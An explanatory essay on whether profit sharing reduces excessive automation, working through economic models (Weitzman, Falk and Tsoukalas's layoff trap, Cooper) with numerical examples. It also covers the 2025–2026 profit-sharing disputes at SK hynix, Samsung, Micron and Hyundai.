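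### Why insiders prefer a fixed wage

Weitzman blamed the rarity of profit sharing on an *externality*, an effect on people who have no part in the decision. A firm that shares profit hires more people and charges lower prices. Most of the benefit goes to job seekers, customers and other firms, so the firm and its existing workers ignore it when they choose a contract. He compared the benefit to clean air and wanted the government to pay for it through lower taxes on profit shares.

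Weitzman (1987), in *Steady State Unemployment under Profit Sharing*, added a conflict between workers. Insiders with secure jobs bargain with the firm over pay, and the firm then decides how many people to hire. If most firms share profit, unemployment is lower and output is higher, but each group of insiders is still better off with a fixed wage.

Harbaugh (2005), in *The effect of employee stock ownership on wage and employment bargaining*, sets out the algebra. If workers don't mind risk, it reduces to

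pay per worker = γ × R / L + (1 − γ) × pay elsewhere

where γ (gamma) is the workers' bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and R / L is revenue after materials per worker. At the example firm R / L is 65 and pay elsewhere is 42, so a bargaining power of about 0.35 gives pay of 50. The share rate does not appear in the formula. If θ rises from zero to 40%, the bargain simply lowers the base wage from 50 to 40 and leaves total pay the same.

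The insiders lose when the firm responds to the lower base wage by hiring more people. Suppose it hires 20, who bring in $45,000 each on average. The owners' income rises from $1.5 million to $1.56 million, but everyone's pay falls to $48,700, so each of the original 100 workers loses about $1,300 a year. The 20 recruits gain $6,700 each if they used to earn $42,000, and far more if they were unemployed, but they had no vote on the contract.

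This result, like Weitzman's others for unionised firms, depends on the firm controlling the number of jobs. Harbaugh adds that if insiders can bargain over the share rate as well as the wage, the outcome is the same as without profit sharing. So a government would have to impose the share, and both the firm and its insiders would have a reason to evade it, much as many British employers sidestepped the purpose of the tax relief.

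### The fixed wage puzzle

A firm and a union may fail to agree on a switch from a fixed wage to profit sharing, even if the union cares about job seekers. Jerger and Michaelis examined two ways they might make the switch.

The obvious way to introduce profit-sharing is to keep workers' average pay the same but make part of it a share of profits. The firm then hires more people because the base wage is lower. At the example firm, the 20 recruits bring in 900 but cost 1,000 if everyone is to earn 50, so the owners' income falls to 1,400. Once the contract's terms are fixed, each recruit adds to the owners' income, so they can't avoid the loss by agreeing to the contract and then not hiring. They do better by refusing it. The union might also refuse if profits are so unpredictable that its members dislike the risk more than they value the extra jobs.

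Alternatively, the firm could offer a share of profit first, hoping the union will ask for a lower base wage in return. In Jerger and Michaelis's model the union does so, but if there is no risk, it lowers the base wage only enough to keep total pay the same. The owners are then no better off than under the first plan, so their best offer is a share of zero. Risk makes profit-sharing even less attractive to the owners, because the union wants a higher base wage as compensation.

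Unless the owners are willing to accept lower profits in exchange for steadier ones, they can benefit from a switch to profit-sharing only if average pay falls. In the example with 20 recruits, pay would have to drop to about 49.2 before the owners did as well as under the fixed wage. The firm and the union would need to bargain over the base wage and the profit share together, and the union would have to value the new jobs enough to accept the pay cut. Jerger and Michaelis think this could happen only in negotiations at individual firms, not in the industry-wide bargaining common in Germany.

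*The Fixed Wage Puzzle* (Michaelis and Jerger, 2011) offers a simpler explanation. Firms and unions that can't think through every alternative may insist on simple conditions, such as that neither profit nor wages fall. These conditions can rule out contracts that would create jobs, even though they seem reasonable. German trade unions set such a condition in the 2000s, when they supported profit sharing only if it came on top of the existing wage. The earlier paper cites German workplace data in which firms that introduced profit sharing did not reduce the base wage. Because the base wage did not fall, those schemes would not have protected jobs from machines.

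These models explain why workers refuse profit sharing at firms that would otherwise grow. Workers' preferences could reverse at a firm that expects to automate. If the example firm expects to install machines costing 30 and lays workers off by seniority, the 60 workers whose jobs are safe would earn 59.3 under the share contract and 50 under a fixed wage. This majority of the workforce would have good reason to ask for a share, but the owners would have good reason to refuse, since they would keep 1,740 with profit sharing and 2,300 without it. *The AI Layoff Trap* also concludes that competing firms would not share profit voluntarily, although its argument is about the spending that firms lose when they lay off each other's customers.

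## Lost spending and the race to automate

Workers are also customers, which may give owners a reason to share profit that doesn't appear in any one firm's accounts. When many firms lay people off at once, each loses sales because of the others' layoffs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms therefore automate more than is good even for their owners. They conclude that profit sharing would reduce this problem only a little.

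### Seven firms with the same customers

Suppose seven firms like the example firm all pay a fixed wage of 50, and each can replace 40 workers with machines costing 35 each. Each replacement saves 15, so a firm that replaces all 40 saves 600. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products. Each displaced worker then has 35 less to spend and buys 17.5 less from the seven firms. That loss is spread evenly, so the firm that laid the worker off loses 2.5 in sales, while its six rivals lose 15 between them.

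The owners' yearly profit depends on what everyone does:

| | Rivals keep their workers | Rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | 1,500 | 900 |
| This firm automates | 2,000 | 1,400 |

Automating adds 500 to a firm's profit whatever its rivals do, so all seven automate. Each ends up with 1,400 instead of the 1,500 it would have had if nobody had automated. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off. Knowing about the problem doesn't solve it, because any owner who promised not to automate would gain 500 by breaking the promise.

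If the machines cost 30 instead, owners would gain slightly. Each firm would save 800 and lose 700 in sales, for a profit of 1,600. But that is far below the 2,300 it would expect if it ignored the lost spending.

### The competitive rate and the cooperative rate

In the full model, a firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. The lost spending per automated task is

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

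where w is the wage, λ is the fraction of their income that workers spend in the sector, and η (eta) is the fraction of lost pay that displaced workers recover. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the task model.) With N equal-sized firms, the fraction of tasks that each automates is

competitive rate = (w − m − ℓ/N) / k

cooperative rate = (w − m − ℓ) / k

where m is the machine cost and k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Both rates have to lie between 0 and 1. The cooperative rate is the one that would earn the owners of all N firms the most in total. The two formulas differ only in how much of the lost spending the firm takes into account.

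In one of the paper's numerical examples, the wage is 1, a machine costs 0.3, half of income is spent in the sector, 30% of lost pay is recovered, there are seven firms, and k is 1. Automating a task then saves 0.7 but reduces spending by 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. Firms automate 65% of tasks (0.7 − 0.05), while the cooperative rate is 35% (0.7 − 0.35).

Each firm's profit rises by about 6% of its original wage bill at 35% automation, but by less than 2% at 65%. Workers' income, including what displaced workers recover, falls by about 25% at the lower level and 46% at the higher one, so firms and workers would both be better off if firms automated less.

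### What a profit share changes

Falk and Tsoukalas next suppose that every firm gives its workers a fraction θ of its profit. Workers spend half of this money in the sector too. The competitive rate becomes

(w − m − ℓ/N′) / k, where N′ = N − λθ(N − 1)

A profit share makes each firm act as if it had fewer rivals. Beyond the cooperative rate, each additional task that one firm automates lowers the total profit of all seven firms. If firms share profit with their workers, bonuses also fall, so workers spend less and the automating firm loses slightly more of its own sales.

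Profit-sharing reduces automation very little. With a 10% profit share, N′ is 6.7 and firms automate 64.8% of tasks. Even if they gave workers all their profit, they would automate 61.3%. The cooperative rate stays at 35% whatever the profit share. A profit share could close the gap between the two rates only if λθ reached 1, which would require firms to share all their profit and workers to spend all their income in the sector.

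Falk and Tsoukalas also show that no firm in the model would share profit voluntarily. If a firm gives its workers an extra dollar, they spend 50 cents in the sector, and the firm gets back a seventh of that, about 7 cents. A single firm therefore has no reason to share profit just to recover lost spending. Many firms do share profit, but they may do so to raise productivity or keep skilled staff, and the model includes neither motive.

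A larger omission is that the model adds the profit share to an unchanged wage, so it leaves out the effect of a lower base wage. If firms instead cut guaranteed pay from 1 to 0.8 and shared 40% of profit, in the same proportions as the example firm, the model would give a rate of about 46%, compared with 64% when the same share is added to an unchanged wage.

Almost all of the reduction in automation comes from the lower base wage, not from workers spending their bonuses. With a base wage of about 0.69 and a share rate of about 51%, automation would fall to the cooperative rate of 35%. This is an extension of the model, not one of Falk and Tsoukalas's results, and it holds only until firms can renegotiate the contract. Still, it means their conclusion applies to a profit share added to the wage, not to every kind of profit sharing.

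### Why Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax

They recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges people for the harm they do to others. The tax on each automated task equals the sales that the firm's rivals lose as a result, ℓ × (1 − 1/N). In the numerical example, the tax is 0.3, which doubles the cost of a machine, and firms then automate 35% of tasks. For the seven firms with machines costing 35, the tax would be 15 per job, and none of them would automate.

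Here is how the policies compare in the numerical example. The row with a lower base wage extends the model:

| Policy | Tasks automated |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage, no policy | 65% |
| 10% profit share on top of the wage | 64.8% |
| All profit shared, on top of the wage | 61.3% |
| Severance of 0.1 per automated task | 56% |
| Base wage of 0.8 with a 40% profit share | 46% |
| Automation tax of 0.3 per task | 35% |

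Severance affects automation more than a profit share on top of the wage does, because the firm pays severance for each task it automates. An ordinary tax on profit has no effect, since it takes the same fraction of profit whether the firm automates or not. A universal basic income doesn't affect automation in this model either, because it gives everyone more to spend but doesn't change the spending lost with each job.

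The tax also raises money. If the government gave all of it to displaced workers, they would lose less income and cut their spending less, so the tax could be lower. In the example, a tax of 0.21 would be enough, displaced workers would recover 51% of their lost pay instead of 30%, and the cooperative rate would rise to about 46%. A profit share, by contrast, goes to people who still have jobs.

The main practical difficulty with an automation tax is deciding what to tax. A tax office can see payrolls and equipment purchases, but it can't easily tell whether new software replaced an employee or helped one. Falk and Tsoukalas think that procurement records and compulsory reporting would allow a rough measure, and that a rough tax would still bring most of the benefits. They acknowledge that a country acting alone might push automation abroad. One advantage of a profit-sharing contract over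 the tax is that it doesn't require anyone to count automated tasks.

Existing taxes may already encourage firms to automate. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective American tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. The labour figure includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, which workers partly get back. Even so, governments could reduce the incentive to automate by narrowing this gap, without having to define which tasks count as automated.

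Unpopular Front's essay *marx keynes and ai* accepts the argument about competition, comparing it to Marx's view that competition forces firms into choices that harm them all. But it calls the tax "kind of milquetoast" and argues that society should coordinate investment. It doesn't test the model's assumptions, on which the size of the problem heavily depends.

### Wages, prices and other sectors

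The basic model holds the wage fixed, but layoffs would probably push wages down, making machines less attractive. If the wage fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 46% of tasks and the cooperative rate would be 22%, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 24. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that wages would have to fall almost to the cost of the machines to close the gap completely, which would do little to help workers. A base wage of 0.8 with a profit share also lowers automation to 46%, but it gives the remaining workers a bonus.

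The treatment of prices is a more serious problem. In the basic model, a machine produces as much as the worker it replaces, so the sector makes the same quantity of goods after the layoffs. If people spend less money on the same goods, the price has to fall. When all seven firms in the example automate, each firm's revenue drops from 8,000 to 7,300, so prices fall by nearly 9%. Each firm's owners lose that 700, but customers who still have their incomes can buy more.

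Falk and Tsoukalas measure the loss in money income and leave out this gain. They admit, when discussing more productive AI, that their measure understates what people can buy. So their claim that automation beyond the cooperative rate harms both workers and owners is correct for money incomes. But it doesn't establish the size of the loss to society, which depends on the resources the machines use up and how long displaced workers stay idle.

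Brian Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes a related objection to a scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026, in which layoffs and falling spending reinforce each other. Albrecht argues that lower prices naturally slow this cycle, because people buy more when things get cheaper. In the layoff model, prices fall without slowing automation, since workers always spend the same fraction of their income in the sector. If cheaper goods attracted spending from other sectors, each firm would recover some of its sales. Firms would recover less if every sector were laying people off at the same time.

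Falk and Tsoukalas say their estimate is cautious because it covers only one sector, while layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But a single-sector model also leaves out income that would come back. When a machine costing 35 replaces a worker paid 50, the machine's maker gets 35 and the owners get 15. The basic model assumes that none of this returns to the seven firms as sales, although machine makers have employees and suppliers who buy things. Finviz reports a similar argument about the Citrini scenario, that extra profit goes to people who will spend or invest it. It also says that the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, but the layoff model has no central bank.

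Other extensions make the problem worse. If a machine produces more than a worker, each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals. When all firms do this, no firm's market share grows, but they automate even more and the tax has to be higher. Letting new firms enter doesn't remove the problem, because with more firms, each one loses a smaller part of the spending it destroys.

Retraining could reverse the result if displaced workers found jobs that paid more than their old ones. In that case η would be above 1, layoffs would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that layoffs on the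 necessary scale had not yet happened.

### How much owners spend

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profit in the sector, an assumption Falk and Tsoukalas relax in an extension. If owners spend half their profit there, the competitive rate falls from 65% to 61.3%, the same as when firms give all their profit to workers who spend half of it. So if owners and workers spend the same fraction of their income in the sector, moving profit from one to the other has no effect on automation. Leaving aside the base wage, profit sharing helps only to the extent that workers spend more of each dollar in the sector than owners do.

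In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) estimates that when expected AI profits add a dollar to the value of people's shares, consumption rises by about 1.6 cents. This is an average weighted by share ownership. The richest 10% of American households hold 87.4% of shares, and Bayraktar assumes that they spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. Everyone else holds 12.6% and spends 7.5 cents.

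The 1.6-cent figure is easy to misread because it measures yearly spending per dollar of wealth, not per dollar of yearly profit. If shares cost 20 times a company's yearly profit, each dollar of share value represents 5 cents of profit a year, and spending 1.6 cents would be about a third of that profit. The spending rates also compare the top fifth by income with everyone else, while the ownership figures group people by wealth. The estimate supports the view that owners spend less of their gains than workers would, but not that they spend almost nothing.

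Bayraktar then adds an assumed 0.5 cents for wage gains among workers in general and subtracts an assumed 2.5 cents for the pay that exposed workers lose. The result is −0.36 cents per dollar of AI rent. Because two of the three inputs are assumptions, this is weak evidence about whether AI is currently raising or lowering demand. If the general wage gain were 0.9 cents instead of 0.5, the result would be positive.

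Bayraktar's full model also lets output, prices and saving adjust. In its pessimistic scenario, automation cuts consumption by about half, while in its optimistic one, consumption rises by 18%. The scenarios differ mainly in how much automation raises productivity, how many low-skilled tasks it replaces and how quickly it makes old equipment obsolete. Ownership affects total consumption much less. In the pessimistic scenario, raising the fraction of automation profits that goes to domestic shareholders from zero to 60% increases consumption by only 1.5% and leaves automation almost unchanged. But these shareholders are mostly wealthy, so this result doesn't show what would happen if workers received the money instead. Even in the optimistic scenario, low-skilled people with little wealth consume less than they would without automation.

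### Cooper's two sectors

A profit share can also support spending by keeping people employed when sales fall. Cooper (1985), in *Sharing Some Thoughts on Weitzman's The Share Economy*, modeled what Weitzman had called a "macroeconomic externality", in which one firm's hiring affects demand for other firms' goods. The model has two sectors whose workers and owners buy from each other. If people in the second sector spend less, fixed-wage firms in the first lay workers off. Those workers then buy less from the second sector, and the fall in spending spreads.

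If firms in the first sector share revenue, they keep their workers and cut prices instead. Pay and profit still fall, so the second sector loses some sales. How much it loses depends on who bears the fall in income and how much of their income they spend.

Suppose wages normally take 80% of the first sector's revenue, and its sales fall by 100. The table shows the first round of lost spending in the second sector, if one group spends 90% of its income there and the other 50%:

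| Pay contract | Workers lose | Owners lose | Spending lost if workers spend 90% and owners 50% | Spending lost if owners spend 90% and workers 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, with layoffs | 80 | 20 | 82 | 58 |
| Base wage plus 40% of revenue | 40 | 60 | 66 | 74 |
| 80% of revenue, no base wage | 80 | 20 | 82 | 58 |

With a base wage and a 40% revenue share, owners absorb more of the fall than they would under a fixed wage. That steadies spending if workers spend a larger fraction of their income than owners do, as Falk and Tsoukalas assume and Bayraktar's figures suggest.

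Cooper emphasised the opposite case, in which sharing steadies the other sector because owners spend more than workers. But this requires the workers' share of revenue to exceed the share that wages took before, so their guaranteed pay would have to be below zero to keep normal pay the same. With any positive base wage, his equations imply that sharing steadies the other sector when workers spend more than owners.

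Cooper also found a contract that helps whichever group spends more. If every firm in the first sector pays workers the same fraction of revenue that wages used to take, with no base wage, workers and owners there lose as much as under a fixed wage. But nobody is laid off and the sector keeps producing, so people in the second sector can buy its goods more cheaply. He adds that this contract would still be better than a fixed wage if people disliked risk, because everyone would take a smaller cut, whereas under a fixed wage each worker might lose all their pay. The comparison covers only a fall in spending, not the introduction of a machine.

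Cooper compared two given contracts without explaining why firms pay fixed wages. The published version, *Share contracts and macroeconomic externalities* (1986), warns that neither is an optimal labour contract, which makes the comparison suspect. For example, if a fixed wage came with severance pay that fully protected laid-off workers, any gain from steadier spending would have to outweigh the protection that workers gave up.

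## The Korean chip bonuses of 2025 and 2026

In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, no firm shares profit voluntarily. South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, agreed to share profit after bargaining with unions. Their bonuses are the largest case of profit sharing in the AI boom, and some Samsung workers expect bonuses of about six times their annual salary.

### The two agreements

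In 2025 SK hynix agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool every year. Operating profit is what a company earns after running costs and depreciation, but before interest and tax. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reported that the company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026. That would create a pool of 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (roughly $500,000) for each of the company's 35,000 employees.

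Samsung's workers wanted something similar. According to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026), membership of their main union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026. The union demanded 15% of operating profit and planned an 18-day strike. The labour minister mediated in person, and the two sides signed a deal on 20 May 2026, about 90 minutes before the strike was due to start.

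The Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that Samsung kept its existing bonus scheme and added a new one for its chip division, which employs about 78,000 people. The new pool is 10.5% of the division's operating profit, with no cap on what one person can receive. The whole division shares 40% of the pool, and the other 60% goes to business units according to their results. Samsung pays the bonus in its own shares, after tax. Workers can sell a third of the shares immediately, another third after a year and the rest after two years.

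The scheme runs for ten years, but it pays only if the division earns at least 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Because the bonus pool jumps from zero to 21 trillion won when profit reaches 200 trillion, shareholders would be better off with a profit of 199 trillion than with anything between 200 and about 222 trillion. If profit were close to the threshold, Samsung would have a reason to bring some costs forward.

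That problem is unlikely to arise in 2026. The chip division earned 89.2 trillion won in the second quarter (권 and 황, 2026, *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'*) and another 106.5 trillion in the third (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold to $22.5 bil*).

Union members approved the agreement on 27 May with 73.7% in favour, on a turnout of 95.5%. Digital Today (2026) reports that 80.6% of voters in the union dominated by chip workers supported the deal, compared with only 21.1% in a union with more members from the division that makes phones and appliances.

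Samsung has not yet paid the new bonus. According to an internal notice of 7 October, the company will pay it in late March or early April 2027, after a vote at the annual shareholders' meeting (Jie, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special bonus in spring 2027*). The notice apparently gives no other method of payment if shareholders vote against using the company's shares (박 and 권, 2026, *삼성전자 반도체 특별성과급, 내년 주총 후 지급…3월 말~4월 초*).

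### Selling to the AI industry and replacing workers

The chip makers earned this money by selling memory chips to companies that build AI, not by replacing the workers who will share it. The bonuses are therefore mainly evidence about how a company shares a *windfall*, a large gain that owes little to anything its workers or owners did that year. They are much weaker evidence about what happens to people who lose their jobs.

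The example firm shows how different the two cases are. Suppose it has the share contract, with a base wage of 40 and a share rate of 40%. In one case, customers pay 800 more for the same goods. In the other, the firm replaces 40 workers with machines costing 30 each, saving 800 compared with the workers' full pay.

| | Before | Customers pay 800 more | Machines save 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after materials | 6,500 | 7,300 | 6,500 |
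| Machines | none | none | 1,200 |
| People employed | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Bonus pool | 1,000 | 1,320 | 1,160 |
| Pay per worker | 50 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Total worker pay | 5,000 | 5,320 | 3,560 |
| Owners keep | 1,500 | 1,980 | 1,740 |

Every worker gains a little from the windfall, and nobody loses a job. Each remaining worker gains more when the machines come in, but workers as a group lose 1,440 a year. A large bonus per head can therefore occur whether workers as a group gain or lose.

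The chip makers are connected to automation as suppliers. When the example firm rents its 40 machines, it pays 1,200 a year to the machine makers, who in turn buy chips. If 800 of the 1,200 ended up as profit at a chip company that shared 10%, that company's workers would receive 80. The 40 people whose jobs the machines took over would receive none of it, because they work for the firm that rents the machines. It is unclear how much of the real demand for AI chips comes from replacing workers, since companies also buy them for research and new products.

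The Korean agreements also don't make labour cheaper. Samsung's deal included the bonus on top of an average wage rise of 6.2%. Korean law makes dismissals difficult, and Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, described the packages as almost "a free option for the workers", who are protected in bad years and paid more in good ones (The Straits Times, *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea*, 2026). Son is right that the workers gave up little guaranteed pay, so the bonuses give the companies no new reason to prefer a worker to a machine.

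Workers who keep their jobs could even gain from a smaller workforce. If SK hynix earned the same profit with 5% fewer people, each remaining worker would receive about 38 million won more from the pool. So far, the chip workers' disputes have been about who shares the pool and how the company pays it, not about shrinking the workforce.

### Who shares within Samsung

Digital Today estimates that if operating profit reaches 340 trillion won in 2026, the pool would be 35.7 trillion won. The 40% shared by the whole division would come to about 180 million won per person. Staff in the foundry unit, which makes chips that other companies have designed, and in System LSI, which designs chips, would receive only this part. Memory workers would get about 450 million won more from their own unit, for a total of about 630 million won.

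By October the estimates had risen to about 750 million won for memory workers and 240 million for those in the other two units (강, 2026, *7.5억 vs 2.4억···삼성전자 DS 성과급, 사업부 따라 3배*). Samsung will withhold 49.5% of the bonus as income tax, so a memory worker would receive shares worth about 380 million won.

The main sticking point in Samsung's negotiations was what to pay staff in loss-making units. The agreement gives them 60% of the division-wide rate, though it delays this reduction for a year. A single share rate avoids the difficulty Samsung faced in dividing bonuses between units. If every unit shares equally, workers in a successful unit subsidise those in a failing one, but if each unit keeps its own bonus, people's pay depends heavily on where the company happened to assign them.

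Workers in the device division, who make phones, televisions and appliances, get shares worth 6 million won, about a hundredth of what a memory worker might receive. By July, a union made up mostly of device workers had 28,569 members, or about 55% of that division's workforce, according to the South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers* (2026). Another union argued that profits from devices had paid for earlier investment in chips, so device workers deserved part of the return.

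That argument has some force, because the chip business might be smaller without the phone business. But the phone profits belonged to Samsung's shareholders, so the argument supports the shareholders' claim to the chip profits at least as well as it supports the device workers' claim.

A union made up mainly of device workers asked the Suwon District Court to halt the May vote, and planned a second request to suspend the agreement itself. It said the main union had breached its duty to represent them fairly by excluding them from voting. Under the October rules, a worker who moves to the chip division from another division qualifies for the bonus month by month. Two people with similar jobs could receive very different amounts if one transferred in January and the other in November.

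The scheme excludes subcontractors' employees. Kwon Soon-won, who heads Korea's Minimum Wage Commission, said that people who clean and maintain the chip plants "also contributed to the performance". *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung, 2026) quotes an unnamed chip-industry official who asked how anyone could measure such contributions. The official said that a supplier of key components may have helped create the profit, but questioned whether the same was true of a company that sold Samsung furniture. The scheme avoids this question by paying only Samsung's own employees, but a cleaner could gain or lose a share just because Samsung changed who employed them.

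### Shareholders' objections

Some shareholders argue that the agreements give away money that belongs to them. The companies calculate the bonus pool from operating profit, before paying taxes or dividends, and originally agreed to it without a shareholder vote. The Korea Shareholders Movement Headquarters filed police complaints against the chief executives of both companies in July 2026, according to Nam (2026) in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*. The group also filed a complaint against the labour minister.

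Samsung also plans to return between 90 and 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and share buybacks, about two and a half to three times Digital Today's estimate of 35.7 trillion won for the bonus pool. The third-quarter dividend alone was 30 trillion won, or 4,601 won per share, up from around 370 won in each of the first two quarters.

The objection about investment is more serious. Unlike the French formula, the pool makes no allowance for a normal return on shareholders' money. If Samsung paid for a new factory from its own funds and its shareholders required a return of 10%, the factory would have to earn about 11.2% before the bonus, since workers would take 10.5% of the profit. This could discourage some investment, though probably not much while chips are so profitable. The extra cost disappears when profit falls below the threshold, because the bonus stops.

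### The debate over "excess" profits

Korean officials agree that the boom has produced an unusual amount of money, but disagree about who should decide how to share it. Kim Young-hoon, the labour minister, proposed "social solidarity wages", a Nordic idea that would use some of the chip makers' gains to raise pay at smaller firms. Lee Jong-sun, who directs a state-run labour education institute, supported the idea because workers at subcontractors helped produce the profits. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) also quotes Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, who objected that current law does not allow a third party to decide what a firm's workers should earn.

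Nobody has settled which profits count as excessive. Jung Heung-jun, a labour expert who spoke at a government forum in July, said officials were using the term for profits far above a company's own past results. He pointed out that they had not decided whether to use operating or net profit. Past results are a poor standard for a business with large booms and slumps. A company recovering from a terrible year could appear to have excess profits, while one that had always earned high profits would not. French law avoids this problem by counting profit above 5% of equity, but Korea has no comparable rule because the labour ministry hasn't proposed any criteria.

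The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, opposed linking bonuses directly to operating profit. In August he said the government was discussing changing two laws so that shareholders would have to approve such bonuses first. The president, Lee Jae Myung, had said in July that disputes over sharing a set portion of operating profit should not count as labour disputes. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions replied that negotiating how to share the results of work was one of a union's most basic roles. If Lee's view became law, unions would probably find it much harder to strike over a profit formula. The threat of a strike was important in winning Samsung's workers their formula.

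The state already receives a large part of the gains. It expects the two companies to pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, roughly twice their combined bonus pools as estimated above. Ministers have proposed saving some of the extra revenue in a national fund, and the president's chief of staff for policy suggested paying it to all citizens as a dividend.

*Million-dollar bonuses, shuttered shops* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that 147,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 had jobs in September than a year earlier. This was the 47th consecutive monthly fall, so the decline began well before the chip bonuses. The figure still shows how many people a scheme limited to chip workers leaves out, and the case for wider sharing does not depend on the bonuses having harmed anyone.

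### SK hynix changes the form of payment

SK hynix had promised to pay its bonus in cash and to keep the scheme for ten years. After one year, management proposed paying 60% of the bonus in shares. The production workers' unions rejected the proposal on 25 August 2026 by 7,535 votes to 7,510, according to *SK하이닉스, 기존 '현금 중심 PS' 완전 정리…자사주 포함 새 체계로* (권, 2026).

Three weeks later the unions accepted an equal split between cash and shares, with 57% in favour. On a bonus of 700 million won, a worker receives 350 million in cash and 210 million in shares in the first year, then 70 million in shares in each of the next two years. Workers can choose to take the whole bonus in shares. To help persuade workers to accept the split, the company immediately paid the deferred fifth of the previous year's cash bonus and held more than 60 briefings, where it explained how it would compensate them for falls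 in the share price.

The company kept the profit-sharing rate at 10%, so the change did not reduce the pool. But paying in shares leaves more cash in the company and adds to the workers' risk, since their jobs, future bonuses and savings now depend on the same business. Protection against a falling share price reduces that risk for the bonus.

The September deal also lets SK hynix postpone up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). This is a very small concession compared with the share contract at the example firm, where a fifth of normal pay depends on profit. Some employees who objected to the new terms formed another union, which had about 3,400 members by mid-September. Individual shareholders also sued the chief executive, arguing that the company should not pay bonuses linked to operating profit without their approval.

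The promise to keep the scheme until 2034 therefore didn't fix its terms, which fits Weitzman's view that pay contracts adjust over time.

### Micron's workers in Taiwan

The Korean agreements influenced negotiations at Micron, an American memory-chip maker with about 15,000 workers in Taiwan. In September 2026 Micron offered them a package that included a special cash bonus of up to NT$1 million, or about 43 million won. The maximum bonus was roughly a fifteenth of what Digital Today expected a Samsung memory worker to receive.

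Focus Taiwan's *Micron Taiwan union rejects one-time reward package* (2026) reports that Micron's Taiwan union demanded a permanent scheme sharing 15% of the company's operating profit. The union wanted the scheme to cover Micron's worldwide profit from the 2027 financial year. A one-off bonus would have left Micron free to decide what to pay next time.

If Micron's workers in Taiwan alone received 15% of its worldwide profit, they would be sharing money that staff in other countries had helped to earn. If all of Micron's staff shared that 15% equally, the workers in Taiwan would each get far less.

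AsiaOne's *Micron's Taoyuan union in Taiwan secures authorisation to strike* (2026) reports that the union at Micron's Taoyuan site said on 7 October that 1,994 members had authorised a strike. The workers walked out for one day on 22 October. About 70% of the union's members then voted against a new profit-sharing offer, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal* (2026), and the two sides planned to resume talks on 27 October.

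### Hyundai and the Atlas robots

Unions in other Korean industries made similar demands, including at companies that sell nothing to AI developers. Workers at the messaging company Kakao went on strike for the first time in June 2026, asking for up to 15% of operating profit. Unions at the telecom operator LG Uplus and the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries asked for at least 30%.

The dispute at Hyundai Motor is the most relevant to automation, because robots there could replace the workers bargaining over the bonus. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai plans to use Atlas robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and later at other factories.

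In 2026, Hyundai's Korean union demanded 30% of the previous year's net profit as a bonus, which would have cost more than 3 trillion won. It also demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions when the company introduced AI (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". More than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted in favour of a strike.

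Hyundai was in a weaker position than the chip makers. Its operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was 30.8% lower than a year earlier, largely because of American tariffs. The union was claiming part of the 2025 profit while profit was falling in 2026.

The union went on strike for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The two sides reached a deal on 25 August. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) gives the main terms, which can be set against what the union had asked for:

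| | Union's demand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 30% of last year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Robots | No deployment without the union's consent | Hyundai shares information, and both sides respond jointly |
| Jobs | Guaranteed employment when AI arrives | 500 new production workers by the end of 2028 |

The agreement also raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won. The union valued the whole package at about 40.8 million won per member, and The Korea Daily estimated the cost at around 15% of operating profit. Members approved it with 61.55% of the vote, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026).

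The union did much better on pay than on robots. The reported terms give it no veto over new machines and do not guarantee existing jobs. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Hyundai's statement that both sides accepted AI and robotics as essential to the company's future. The 500 new jobs equal about 1.3% of the union's membership and could easily be fewer than the number of workers who retire. American dockworkers got more for accepting machines in 1960, but they already had work rules that employers were willing to pay to remove.

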